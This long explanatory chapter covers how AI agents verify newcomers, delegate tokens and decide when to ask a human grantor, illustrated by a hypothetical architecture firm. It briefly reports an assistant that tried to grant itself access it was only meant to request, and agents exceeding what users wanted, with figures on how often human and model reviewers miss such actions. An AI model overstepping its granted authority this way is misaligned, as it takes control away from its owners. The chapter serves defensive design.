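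Limits written into an agent's credentials would not yet help many organisations. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret that a program sends with its requests. When several agents share one, a server can't distinguish between them, so it can't apply different limits to each.

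According to the documentation for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online shopping by agents, AP2 payment mandates are an optional extension that takes effect only when both the business and the agent's platform support it. PayPal says trust in AP2 rests for now on signed mandates and curated lists of approved participants. Where such lists apply, an agent with no merchant constraint can pay merchants the user doesn't know, but only those the payment companies have already admitted.

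## Checking a party the system has not met before

A field such as `recipient_rule` tells the file server what a recipient must satisfy, but somebody still has to find out whether the lighting designer satisfies it. A per-party check is a decision, made when the agent is about to act, on whether the permission covers this particular party. It has six steps:

1. Establish who or what is asking.
2. Find out on whose behalf they are asking.
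3. Verify the attribute that the permission depends on.
4. Apply the policy.
5. Enforce the result outside the language model.
6. Record the request, the evidence and the result.

The firm also has to check newcomers who don't ask the agent for anything. For example, when a designer tells the agent to send a file to the client's lawyer, the firm has to check the lawyer as well as the designer.

### What counts as evidence

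| Step | Acceptable evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is asking | A login at a service the firm trusts, or a signature made with a key the firm can tie to one party | A name, logo or job title in a message |
| On whose behalf | A login by that person, or a delegation signed by her or her employer | "I'm writing for the project manager" |
| The attribute | A record kept by whoever is responsible for the fact, such as the staff records | The requester's description of her own role |
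| The policy | The grantor's written rule, applied by ordinary program code | The model's impression that the request is reasonable |
| Enforcement | A file server or mail intermediary that can refuse the act | An instruction telling the agent not to send the file |
| The record | An entry in a log that the agent cannot alter | The agent's own account of what it did |

An impostor can write "I'm on the Harbour team" as easily as a lighting designer who is on the team, so the agent can't use that claim to tell them apart. Evidence helps only if a genuine party can produce it more easily than an impostor can. The agent can still use a claim to decide what to check. If the designer gives her name and says the project lead hired her, the agent can search the staff records for her name.

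When the requester is software, Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four possible answers to "who is asking": the trained model, the agent configured from it, the running process, and the authority delegated to it by a person or organisation. A certificate for the process can show that the request comes from a trusted machine, but not what the software will do next. The second step is to look for the delegated authority, because only that can be traced to someone with legal responsibility. It is also the hardest to check. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain in which one agent delegates to another.

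Because a persuasive message can mislead the model, the policy and its enforcement belong outside it. The program that enforces the decision must also act on the same thing the check examined. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that first identifies the object a request refers to, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object. For a Harbour file, this means checking the actual delivery address, since two people in an address book can share a name.

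The log should include refusals. Otherwise the director will learn about strangers who got in, but not about colleagues whom the agent turned away.

### Setting conditions before anyone asks

In ordinary OAuth, the person who consents is normally the one using the program, and must be present to do so. User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0, an OAuth extension published in 2018 by the Kantara Initiative, an industry association, lets someone other than a resource's owner request access to it. The owner tells an authorisation server in advance what a requester must prove. In March, months before anyone thought of hiring a lighting designer, the director could have required any requester to prove they had a current Harbour assignment and a signed confidentiality agreement.

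Suppose the designer's program then asks the file server for a floor plan without a token. The file server gets a "permission ticket" for that plan from the authorisation server and gives it to her program, along with the authorisation server's address. Her program sends the ticket to the authorisation server with evidence about her, such as a signed statement from the staff records system. The authorisation server can issue a token, ask for more evidence or refuse without involving the director, or it can hold the request until the director decides.

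UMA standardises the exchange but not the conditions, so whoever runs the authorisation server still has to decide which evidence to trust. The requester's software must support UMA too. The lighting designer has only sent an email, so the firm's own systems would have to look up her records.

### Connecting programs that have no prior relationship

A similar problem arises with software in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent may find a tool whose operator has never heard of the agent, but OAuth traditionally relies on the operator having registered the agent's software beforehand. Under MCP's *Client Registration* (2026), a program that has already registered with the tool's login service uses its existing registration details. Otherwise it should use a Client ID Metadata Document, if the login service supports it. An older method, in which a program registers itself on the spot,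 remains only for compatibility.

With the newer method, the program's identifier is a secure web address. The developer publishes a short document at that address containing the program's name and return addresses. The login service fetches the document and checks that the identifier inside matches the web address exactly and that the return address in the request is listed there. It then shows the user a consent page and, if the user agrees, sends the usual OAuth code to the return address.

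A successful check proves that whoever controls the web address published those details, and that the code will go to a return address they listed. It doesn't prove that the developer is honest or that the program does what its name suggests.

The proof is weaker for programs on the user's own computer. Their return address is often `localhost`, which means "this machine", so a malicious program there can present a well-known program's identifier and collect the code itself. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the metadata document cannot prevent this on its own, and the login service must clearly display the host name of the return address. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the draft standard behind the method, recommends that programs able to keep a key secret provide stronger proof by publishing a public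 key and signing their requests.

A web address can also change hands, and Parecki and Smith warn that someone who acquires a program's expired domain could assume the program's identity. They suggest that a login service might show extra warnings for recently registered domains, or to the first 100 users who authorise a program. These warnings may discourage fraud, but a long-established domain is not evidence that the director wants its owner to read the minutes.

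The method also identifies only the side that connects. If the Harbour agent used it to connect to the hosted summarising service, the service would learn which program was connecting. The firm would learn nothing about the service beyond its web address, even though the firm's minutes would be at risk.

### Permission to make contact

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run themselves and reach through ordinary messaging apps, so strangers can write to it too. Its *Access control and allowlists* describes four ways to handle direct messages. By default, an unknown sender receives a pairing code, and the assistant ignores the sender until the owner approves that code. Codes expire after an hour, and each channel can have at most three requests waiting. The owner can instead admit only senders on a list, ignore all direct messages, or admit anybody, which requires an explicit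 entry in the settings.

OpenClaw applies these rules before it processes the message, so a stranger can't persuade the model to make an exception. How much a pairing code proves depends on how the owner checks it. If the Harbour firm used this method, the lighting designer could read her code to the director over the phone, and the director could connect the messaging account to a person the firm had hired. A director who approved the code without checking whose it was would know only that somebody had an account. Approval only lets her write to the assistant, so the firm would still need a rule about which files she may have.

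*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) separates contact from later requests more formally. In its design for communication between agents, a central service called the Provider registers users after an outside identity service confirms that they are human. Users then register their agents. Because an agent's identifier includes its user's email address, anyone who verifies the agent also learns whom it acts for.

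Each user writes a contact policy, which lists patterns of identifiers and a budget for each. Syros and colleagues give this example, where an asterisk stands for any text:

| Agents that match | Budget |
|---|---|
| `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | 15 |
| `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | 10 |
| `*@company.com:*` | 25 |
| `bob@mail.com:*` | 100 |

The most specific match applies, so Alice's calendar agent gets 15 even though the third rule would give it 25. An agent that matches no rule can't make contact. Like an attribute rule, the list covers new agents, such as a calendar agent that someone at the company sets up next year.

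The budget is a number of one-time keys. When an agent requests contact with another, the Provider checks the policy, gives it one key and reduces its remaining budget by one. The two agents use the key to derive a shared secret, and the receiving agent issues a token encrypted with that secret. The token specifies when it expires, how many requests it allows and which agent may use it. The receiving agent checks all three on every request, without involving the Provider. If each token allowed ten requests, Alice's calendar agent could make at most 150 before the user had to raise its budget.

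Syros and colleagues model the added time for *m* requests as

*c*(*m*) = (*r* + *t*) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉

where *r* is the time for a message to reach the Provider and a reply to return, *t* is the time spent on cryptography (about 7 milliseconds) and *Q* is the number of requests per token. The last term, rounded up, is the number of tokens needed. A larger *Q* saves time but lets a compromised agent make more requests before it has to return to the Provider.

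With agents in Asia and Europe, the Provider on the US west coast and ten requests per token, the paper reports an overhead of 0.165 seconds. Scheduling a meeting took about 51 seconds in total, filing an expense report 28 and writing a blog post 365, so the overhead was about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.05 per cent respectively. (The paper's text gives the 0.6 per cent figure for the meeting, but its timings show that it belongs to the expense report.) Almost all of the total time was spent waiting for the language model, so skipping the check to save time is not justified.

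They also tried eight attacks. The protocol blocked seven, including one that used a stolen token and one in which an agent outside the contact policy tried to make contact. In the eighth, the malicious agent had a valid token, and the protocol could only limit how many requests it made and for how long. The token has no field that limits what an agent may request. If the client's agent were on the Harbour agent's contact list, the firm would still need a separate rule to stop it from obtaining the cost estimate.

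The design also relies on the Provider to follow the rules. As *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) explains, the Provider keeps the register and enforces the contact policies. A dishonest Provider could therefore issue keys to agents that a user had excluded.

### Access through the company's own login service

Within one company, the identity provider through which staff sign in can act as a broker, vouching for a program that is new to a tool. MCP added a method for this, Cross App Access, in November 2025. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes it as shifting authorisation from the individual to the organisation.

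Suppose the Harbour agent needs to use the firm's calendar application. The agent's software requests access from the firm's identity provider. The provider checks the firm's policy and issues a signed statement, which the software presents to the calendar application's login service. That service already accepts the firm's logins, so it trusts the statement and issues an access token. An administrator sets the policy once, and employees don't have to approve each connection.

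The Harbour firm can't use its identity provider to check a party outside the company. The client's agents get their identities from the client's provider, and the firm's provider has no record of them. The two companies could agree to accept each other's logins, or the firm could open a guest account for the client's project manager, but they would have to arrange either one in advance. The lighting designer is an easier case because the firm can give her an account on her first day.

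### Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves

Agents from different companies have no widely adopted way to identify themselves to one another. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents using its website to identify themselves with a short piece of text in their requests. Meta's Muse, launched on 8 September 2026, does not include this text, which was one of Amazon's reasons for blocking it on 20 September.

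Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports Amazon's complaints that Meta had not told it Muse would use the store, that Muse "doesn't identify itself when it browses", and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use credentials held in secure storage without seeing them, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. Muse works through an ordinary browser, and Meta told users that its browsing "will appear as your activity". Amazon can therefore tell from a login which customer's account is in use, but not whether the customer or Muse is using it.

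The text Amazon demands would be poor evidence of an agent's identity, since any program can send any text. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares it to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door. The text would help Amazon recognise only those agents whose makers are willing to have them recognised.

Those makers also have a reason not to identify their agents. Search Engine Journal examined Amazon's robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch, and found that it bars 99 named agents from the whole site, including a Google shopping agent. A developer whose agent identifies itself can expect similar treatment. Shopify, by contrast, has confirmed that Muse can complete purchases through its platform. A signed identifier would solve the problem of weak evidence, but it wouldn't settle whether a shop may turn away an agent that its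 customer has chosen. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity left that question to contract law.

NIST, the US standards institute, has started work on agent identity, but its focus is on organisations that can see and control the agents in their systems. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence issued a draft concept paper in early 2026 and took comments until 2 April. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asks in the paper whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to one task, how to issue and revoke its credentials, and how to trace its actions back to the person who authorised them. The proposed project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth and produce a practical guide. NIST had not committed to the project at that stage, and at the end of April Otsuka and colleagues noted that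 the paper contained no implementation guidance. Even a finished guide might do little to help the Harbour firm when somebody else's agent contacts it.

### Two requests, step by step

In May the lighting designer emails the Harbour agent to ask for the floor plans. In August the client's project manager starts using a scheduling agent, a product that a software company runs for thousands of customers. The scheduling agent asks the Harbour agent when the team could meet for a site visit. By then the director has given the Harbour agent permission to tell the project manager, or anyone acting for her, when the team is free.

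| Step | Lighting designer | Client's scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is asking? | The email comes from the address in her signed agreement and passes the mail system's sender checks | The signature matches the key that the software company publishes |
| On whose behalf? | Her own, as a freelancer working for the firm | The request names the project manager, but neither she nor her employer has signed anything to support it |
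| Is the attribute verified? | Yes: the staff records show a current Harbour assignment, and the register shows her confidentiality agreement | No: the permission depends on acting for the manager, which remains unproven |
| What does the policy allow? | Drawings, but not the cost estimate | Nothing, because the policy treats "not proven" as a refusal |
| What enforces it? | The file server opens the floor plans to her account and to nobody else | The calendar application releases no times |
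| What does the log contain? | The request, both records, the rule and the files shared | The request, the missing proof and the refusal |

The designer has her plans within seconds, and the director, who was notified when the project lead signed her agreement, doesn't have to do anything. The weak point is her mailbox, because an intruder who could read and send her email would pass the first three steps. So the file server shares the plans with an account that has its own login, instead of letting the agent attach them to a reply.

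The firm refused the scheduling agent's request even though the manager really had asked the agent to arrange the visit. The signature identifies the software company but not which of its customers is asking. An employee of a rival design firm who used the same product could have typed in the manager's name and sent a request with an equally valid signature.

The other systems wouldn't have helped that day. MCP's registration method would have identified the same software company again, and Cross App Access would have had no record of the client's agent. SAGA would have tied the agent to the manager's email address, but only if both sides had registered with the same Provider. The director could have decided that free times are harmless enough to share with any scheduling agent that names the manager. That would be a sensible policy for some firms, but only the director, not the agent, can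 adopt it, even when a request has stalled.

The Harbour agent writes to the manager at the address the firm already has for her, not one supplied in the request, and asks her to confirm. She is travelling and replies the next morning. By then the project lead has filled the afternoon she wanted, and the site visit moves back a week. If the software company includes a customer number in what it signs, the firm can now record hers, and her agent's next request will pass. Otherwise, the Harbour agent will have to write to her every time.

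## Deciding when to ask the person who gave the permission

As the delayed site visit showed, asking has drawbacks even when it is the right choice. When a check leaves doubt about a newcomer, the agent can serve the newcomer, refuse, or ask the grantor. Some acts, such as sending the cost estimate to the client's lawyer, always need individual authorisation. For everything else, the grantor needs a way to decide which doubts are worth an interruption.

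### Comparing the three costs

Let *p* be the chance that the grantor would object to serving this newcomer, *H* the harm of wrongly serving someone, *B* the benefit lost by wrongly refusing someone, and *c* the burden of an interruption, including any delay. The expected loss is *pH* from serving, (1 − *p*)*B* from refusing, and *c* from asking. The agent should choose the option with the smallest expected loss.

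Suppose three people ask for the same Harbour drawing, and the director sets *H* at 500 euros, *B* at 10 and *c* at 2.

| Who asks | *p* | Serve | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighting designer, whose records are in order | 0.2% | €1.00 | €9.98 | €2.00 | Serve |
| A structural engineer hired by the client | 1% | €5.00 | €9.90 | €2.00 | Ask |
| An employee of a rival design firm | 95% | €475.00 | €0.50 | €2.00 | Refuse |

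With these figures, the agent should serve when *p* is below 0.4 per cent, refuse when it is above 80 per cent, and ask in between. The range for asking is wide because an interruption costs much less than a mistake. When *p* = *B*/(*B* + *H*), about 2 per cent, serving and refusing have the same expected cost of about 9.80 euros. An answer is never worth more than that, so if an interruption cost the director 10 euros, the agent should never ask about this drawing.

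*p* is the hardest number to estimate. The difference between 0.2 and 1 per cent changes what the agent should do, and nobody can judge such small chances by instinct. The director will find it easier to sort newcomers into a few groups, such as people with complete staff records and people the client has introduced, and choose one treatment for each group. *H* must also include harm to other people, or the agent will be too ready to disclose things that embarrass only the client's staff.

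### When the person answering is tired

This calculation assumes that the director reads every question and gives the right answer. Let *q* be the chance that a tired director approves a request they would have refused after reading it properly. Asking then costs *c* + *pqH*, and is the cheapest option only when

*c* / ((1 − *q*)*H*) < *p* < (*B* − *c*) / (*B* + *qH*)

| Chance of approving a bad request (*q*) | Ask when *p* is between |
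|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% and 80% |
| 10% | 0.44% and 13.3% |
| 50% | 0.8% and 3.1% |
| 86.4% | Never |

At 50 per cent, asking about the engineer costs 4.50 euros, hardly less than the 5 euros for sending him the drawing without asking.

As the director tires, the upper limit falls much faster than the lower one rises. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the director would object to a newcomer, an attentive director is worth asking. But if the director approves one bad request in ten, asking costs 12 euros and refusing costs 8. Tiredness is therefore mostly a reason to refuse doubtful newcomers, though it also strengthens the case for serving, without asking, the newcomers the director is most likely to accept.

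### How often people approve too much

The 86.4 per cent in the last row comes from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure is not an error rate. To measure errors, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

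The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing these requests with automatic review. A director protecting the firm's own files would probably catch more bad requests. But in the drawing example, asking could be worthwhile only if the director caught more than about 20 per cent of them, and the testers caught less than that even when fresh.

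Fatigue is not the only problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 113 participants in the analysis fell into three groups:

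- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people decided only the ten actions that a model had referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones.
- 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules in advance blocked the fewest excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. When asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided everything. They answered about 11 questions each, compared with 18 in the other group, so a larger number of prompts can't explain the difference.

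The comparison is imperfect because participants who wrote rules saw a question only where they had chosen "ask", and Yan later recruited extra people for that group alone. Some approvals may also have been sensible. All 31 rule-writers asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many travellers would welcome that call even though they hadn't requested it. Even so, a grantor who writes "ask me" still has to make the decision later.

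Professionals also vary in how closely they monitor an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found, through interviews and a survey of software practitioners, that this depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent, but also on time and fatigue.

### Predicting the answer

Software can try to predict the grantor's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in various situations, including health, finance and entertainment. Their predictor combined a language model, which learned from the user's own choices, with a method that used the choices of similar users. It matched participants' decisions 85.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 66.9 per cent with no history for a user, and choices from one to four earlier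 queries improved it by 10.8 per cent. Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent when the predictor answered only if it was highly confident, but this left some decisions unmade.

These rates are useful for minor disclosures but not for serious ones. Suppose 5.6 per cent of the predictor's confident approvals were wrong. In the drawing example, relying on such an approval would cost 28 euros on average, fourteen times as much as asking. If the possible harm were only 20 euros, relying on the approval would cost 1.12 euros on average, less than asking, so the agent should rely on it. The actual error rate for approvals could be higher or lower, because the 5.6 per cent figure combines wrong approvals with wrong refusals.

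None of these figures is an error rate for parties new to the user. Anthropic's testers judged commands, and Wu and colleagues wanted their predictor to handle unfamiliar types of data, not unfamiliar recipients. Yan's simulated agent contacted parties the user hadn't mentioned, including the airport, but Yan didn't compare familiar parties with unfamiliar ones. The closest test is in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where the reviewing model missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, some of them to untrusted destinations.

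*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example in which someone the agent doesn't know emails it to ask for the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether this person is a relative. The researchers built six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios. They found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, though no single design was best everywhere. But three artificial responders answered the assistants' questions instead of people, so the findings can't show how often a real user would recognise the relative.

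### What a question should show

An attentive person also needs enough information to answer. A prompt such as "Allow the agent to share a file?" would look the same for the engineer and the lawyer. A useful question names the party, the act, the information and how long the permission lasts:

> A structural engineer has asked for the ground-floor plan. The client's office confirms that it hired him, but he has not signed our confidentiality agreement. Should I send him a link that opens only this plan and expires on Friday?

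The missing agreement is the reason for the doubt, so the director shouldn't have to look for it. If the director doesn't reply, the agent should keep holding the file, because they may not have seen the question.

The record of an answer should cover only what the person was asked. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical employee who asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. Her confirmation records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. It expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard needs a new confirmation. The article also warns that a confirmation is worthless if the agent can click the approve button itself, and suggests a passkey or a biometric check for riskier requests.

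People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to a series of small steps. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic, although this may be because plans contain more to disagree with. Still, if the consultancy has four engineers who need drawings, one question about all four will take less of the director's attention than four separate questions.

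### Why "always allow" needs its own decision

When the director says yes to the question about the engineer, the software may offer to remember the answer. "Always allow" could cover this plan for this engineer, any drawing for this engineer, or any file for anyone the client hires. In each case, the director has created a new standing permission while thinking about one request. IsolateGPT and GAAP, two of the proposed systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, treat each user decision as a policy update and apply it to later requests. Yan reports that Brigham and colleagues found in simulations that a rule made from one decision may not fit a later case.

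Under the cost rule, the button is worth using only if the expected loss from an objection, *pH*, is less than the 2 euros of attention it saves the director on each later request. If later requests under the remembered rule carry a 1 per cent chance of an objection, the expected loss is 5 euros per request, and the firm loses 3 euros by not asking. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, the firm gains 1 euro. The remembered rule must therefore be worded narrowly enough to keep *p* below 0.4 per cent, and "any file for anyone the client hires" is plainly too broad.

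Users seldom keep such rules narrow. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad because they let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. Someone who only wanted to stop the interruptions may not have noticed how much the rule covered.

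An expiry date would help. The director could let the engineer receive drawings until his part of the project ends. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest a more general system in which an agent pays for temporary extra permissions from a budget that refills over time. The price rises when the agent asks repeatedly, and also as it gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. They multiply the price by

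*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent has already used. One such combination is reading untrusted messages, reading sensitive data and sending information outside. With one of the three, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third at any price. A Harbour agent that had read a stranger's email and then the cost estimate could not send external mail in the same session, however often the stranger pressed it. Parkinson and colleagues offer this as a concept and have not tested it.

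### Whose answer counts

Only the grantor, or someone the grantor has delegated the decision to, can give approval. The project lead's authority over staffing, for example, doesn't extend to the cost estimate. A deadline doesn't give anyone extra authority.

The Biometric Update article describes a real test in which the person responsible for a dashboard was away and the user's deadline was the next day. The assistant was built only to file access requests, but it tried to grant the access itself. A grantor who expects to be away can prevent such an impasse by naming a deputy beforehand. For Harbour, the permission could let the office manager decide about drawings while the director is on holiday, but require decisions about the estimate to wait until the director returns.

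Relayed approvals are harder to judge. Suppose the client's scheduling agent writes, "Your director has agreed that I may see the minutes." The agent may be lying or mistaken, or it may have turned a limited approval into a broad one. Zhou and Zhang say that if an approval covers sending a report to one recipient, any summary of the approval should keep that limit. The Harbour agent should look for the director's answer in a record that the scheduling agent can't edit, or ask the director through an address it already has.

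Anthropic and OpenAI have written similar rules for their models. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, if an agent without the authority to give an approval relays one, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved, and should check consequential approvals against other information. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* give no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, attachments or tool outputs. If the lawyer forwards an email in which the director appears to agree, a model following that rule would treat the email as something to verify. Both documents describe how a model should behave, so they don't replace enforcement outside the model.

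Agents that hand work to other agents can lose track of who approved what. In Claude Code, a main agent may give part of a task to a subagent, which receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be. A reviewer looking only at the subagent would conclude that a user had authorised the task. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the main agent hands it over, while a reviewer can still compare it with what the user said.

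### Model judgement and written rules

People who can't answer every permission question must leave some decisions to a model's judgement or to rules written in advance. Wu and colleagues favour prediction because agents need more pieces of data than people can reasonably evaluate one at a time. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started by default in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions that the standing rules haven't already settled. The testers in the experiment had caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and this model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Written rules look weaker than model judgement if most users either allow nearly everything or write "ask".

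However, the planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas an email with a cost estimate attached looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know that the recipient works for the other side. In another test, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and the reviewing model missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Deciding whether a permission covers a newcomer requires the same judgement about consent. The reviewer is also given only the user's messages and the agent's actions, because text from files and websites might contain an attack, so it could not read the staff record that shows who the lighting designer is.

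Michael and Roesner add that such reviewers give users little insight into their decisions or control over them, and can respond differently to the same request. A director can read a written rule before it takes effect and know what it will do, but a rule in everyday language often needs a model to apply it. Yan built a program that sorted tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that a user could forbid a whole category. It failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4 per cent that it should have let through.

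Better models would reduce these errors, but part of the dispute is about what makes a permission valid. An accurate prediction is as good as an answer if it is enough that the grantor would have agreed, but not if the grantor must have communicated something that covers the act. Agency law is closer to requiring communication, since an agent's belief about what the principal wants must rest on what the principal has said or done. But a director can also write a rule such as "Use your judgement about drawings," which permits the agent to decide for itself.

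Letting the agent use its own judgment is reasonable where mistakes would do little harm. The Harbour director could let the agent judge which early sketches would help a consultant the client has introduced. But it would need a specific rule or a direct answer from the director before sending anyone new the minutes or the cost estimate.

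## Limiting what the agent hands on to other agents and services

An agent that is allowed to do a job itself may still need help with it. In July the Harbour agent could use the hosted summarising service in two ways. It could give the service a credential to fetch the minutes from the file server, which would hand on authority, or it could read the minutes itself and upload the text, which would hand on information. The credential expires and the server can refuse it next time, but the uploaded text stays on the other company's computers.

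Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two separate graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where content came from and where it can go. The summarising service belongs in both because it may receive a credential and also sends back text that the agent will read.

### Who may appoint a helper

Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for its principal. The agent may appoint a subagent only if it has authority to do so, and it is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The agent may have this authority even if the principal never mentioned subagents, since an agent's authority includes acts incidental to its task. But the agent needs some basis for thinking that its authority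 covers this kind of help.

The rule about responsibility is hard to apply to software. A human assistant who hired a careless typist would have to answer to the director. The Harbour agent has no money or job to lose, so the firm bears any loss unless a contract shifts it to the service or the agent's maker. Bucci and colleagues conclude that an agent can never be the responsible party. This is a good reason to be stricter about the agent's authority to appoint helpers, because the director can't count on recovering the loss from the agent that chose them.

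Section 8.05 separately bars an agent from communicating the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. Uploading the minutes to get a digest would serve the director's purpose, but letting the service use them to improve its product would serve a third party's. An agent's authority to appoint a helper therefore doesn't determine what it may tell the helper, or what the helper may do with that information.

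### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the firm has signed a contract with the summarising service and wants it to fetch the minutes directly. If nothing tied the agent's token to the agent's key, the agent could lend the service that token, but the file server could not then distinguish the service from the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a better method, in which a program trades one token for another at the login service.

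The request can include two tokens. The `subject_token` identifies the party on whose behalf somebody is acting, here the director. The `actor_token` identifies the party that will act, here the summarising service. The login service checks both, applies its own policy and may issue a new token like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "director",
  "aud": "file-server",
  "scope": "minutes.read",
  "exp": 1784023200,
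  "act": {
    "sub": "summarising-service",
    "act": { "sub": "harbour-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field identifies the party acting now, and the `act` field nested inside it identifies the agent that held the authority before that party. A longer chain would have more layers. If the request contained no `actor_token`, the new token could only let the service impersonate the director, and the file server's log would show that the director had read the minutes.

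Another field, `may_act`, identifies a particular party that is allowed to act for the subject. The login service can check the `subject_token` for this field before it agrees to the exchange. But a token issued in March could not have identified a service that the agent found in July. For delegates not known in advance, the login service needs its own rule, such as "any service with a current contract in the firm's register".

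The standard leaves much to that rule. Jones and colleagues allow the new token to be narrower than the old one but don't require it. They also warn that a request can be broader than it looks, because it asks for every listed scope at every listed service. A program that asks for "read" and "share" at the file server and the mail service is asking for four rights, when it may have needed only two.

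The file server must base its decision on the main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the director wanted to refuse any request that had passed through the client's scheduling agent, the login service would have to apply that rule before issuing the token, because the file server could not apply it from the inner `act` fields.

The fields may also differ between companies. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across different kinds of token, or to indicate what kind of entity an actor is. It proposes a fix, but is still an early draft.

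### Adding limits without asking the issuer

Each token exchange requires the login service. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting that service. Passing on a permission with limits added and none removed is called attenuation, and a macaroon enforces it cryptographically.

A macaroon depends on a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the file server has a secret key *K* and gives the Harbour agent a macaroon with the identifier *id*, which permits reading all Harbour files. Its signature is

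*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

Before passing it to the summarising service, the agent adds two limits, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats. It uses each signature as the key for the next:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "file = minutes")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "time < 18:00")

The service receives *id*, the text of both limits and *s*₂, but neither of the earlier signatures. It can add a third limit by using *s*₂ as a key. It would need *s*₁ to remove the time limit, and it can't calculate *s*₁ from *s*₂. Changing "18:00" to "23:00" doesn't work either, since the altered text would need a different signature. When the service asks for the minutes, the file server starts from *K*, recalculates the chain and compares the result with *s*₂. Then it checks whether the request satisfies each limit.

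The limits bind only those who receive the narrowed macaroon. The agent still has *s*₀, so an outsider who tricked it into sending the original would get all the Harbour files. Only the file server can verify the macaroon, because verification requires *K*, and anyone else who had *K* could forge one. In this simple form, a macaroon works for anyone who has a copy.

A third-party caveat limits who can use a copied macaroon by requiring proof about the holder from another party. For example, if the agent emails a macaroon for the floor plans to the Harbour mailing list, which includes the client's lawyer, the caveat can require proof that the holder is the lighting designer, the only person meant to use it.

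1. The agent's software picks a random key *r* and encrypts it twice. The login service can open one copy, which also contains the condition "logged in as the lighting designer". The file server can open the other, because the agent encrypted it with the macaroon's current signature, which the server can recalculate.
2. The software adds both copies to the macaroon as a caveat and calculates a new signature over them.
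3. The designer's software sends the first copy to the login service, which asks her to log in.
4. The login service issues a second macaroon, signed with a chain that starts from *r*. It can make this proof valid for only a few minutes.
5. Her software ties the proof to the original macaroon and sends both to the file server, which recovers *r* and checks the two signatures.

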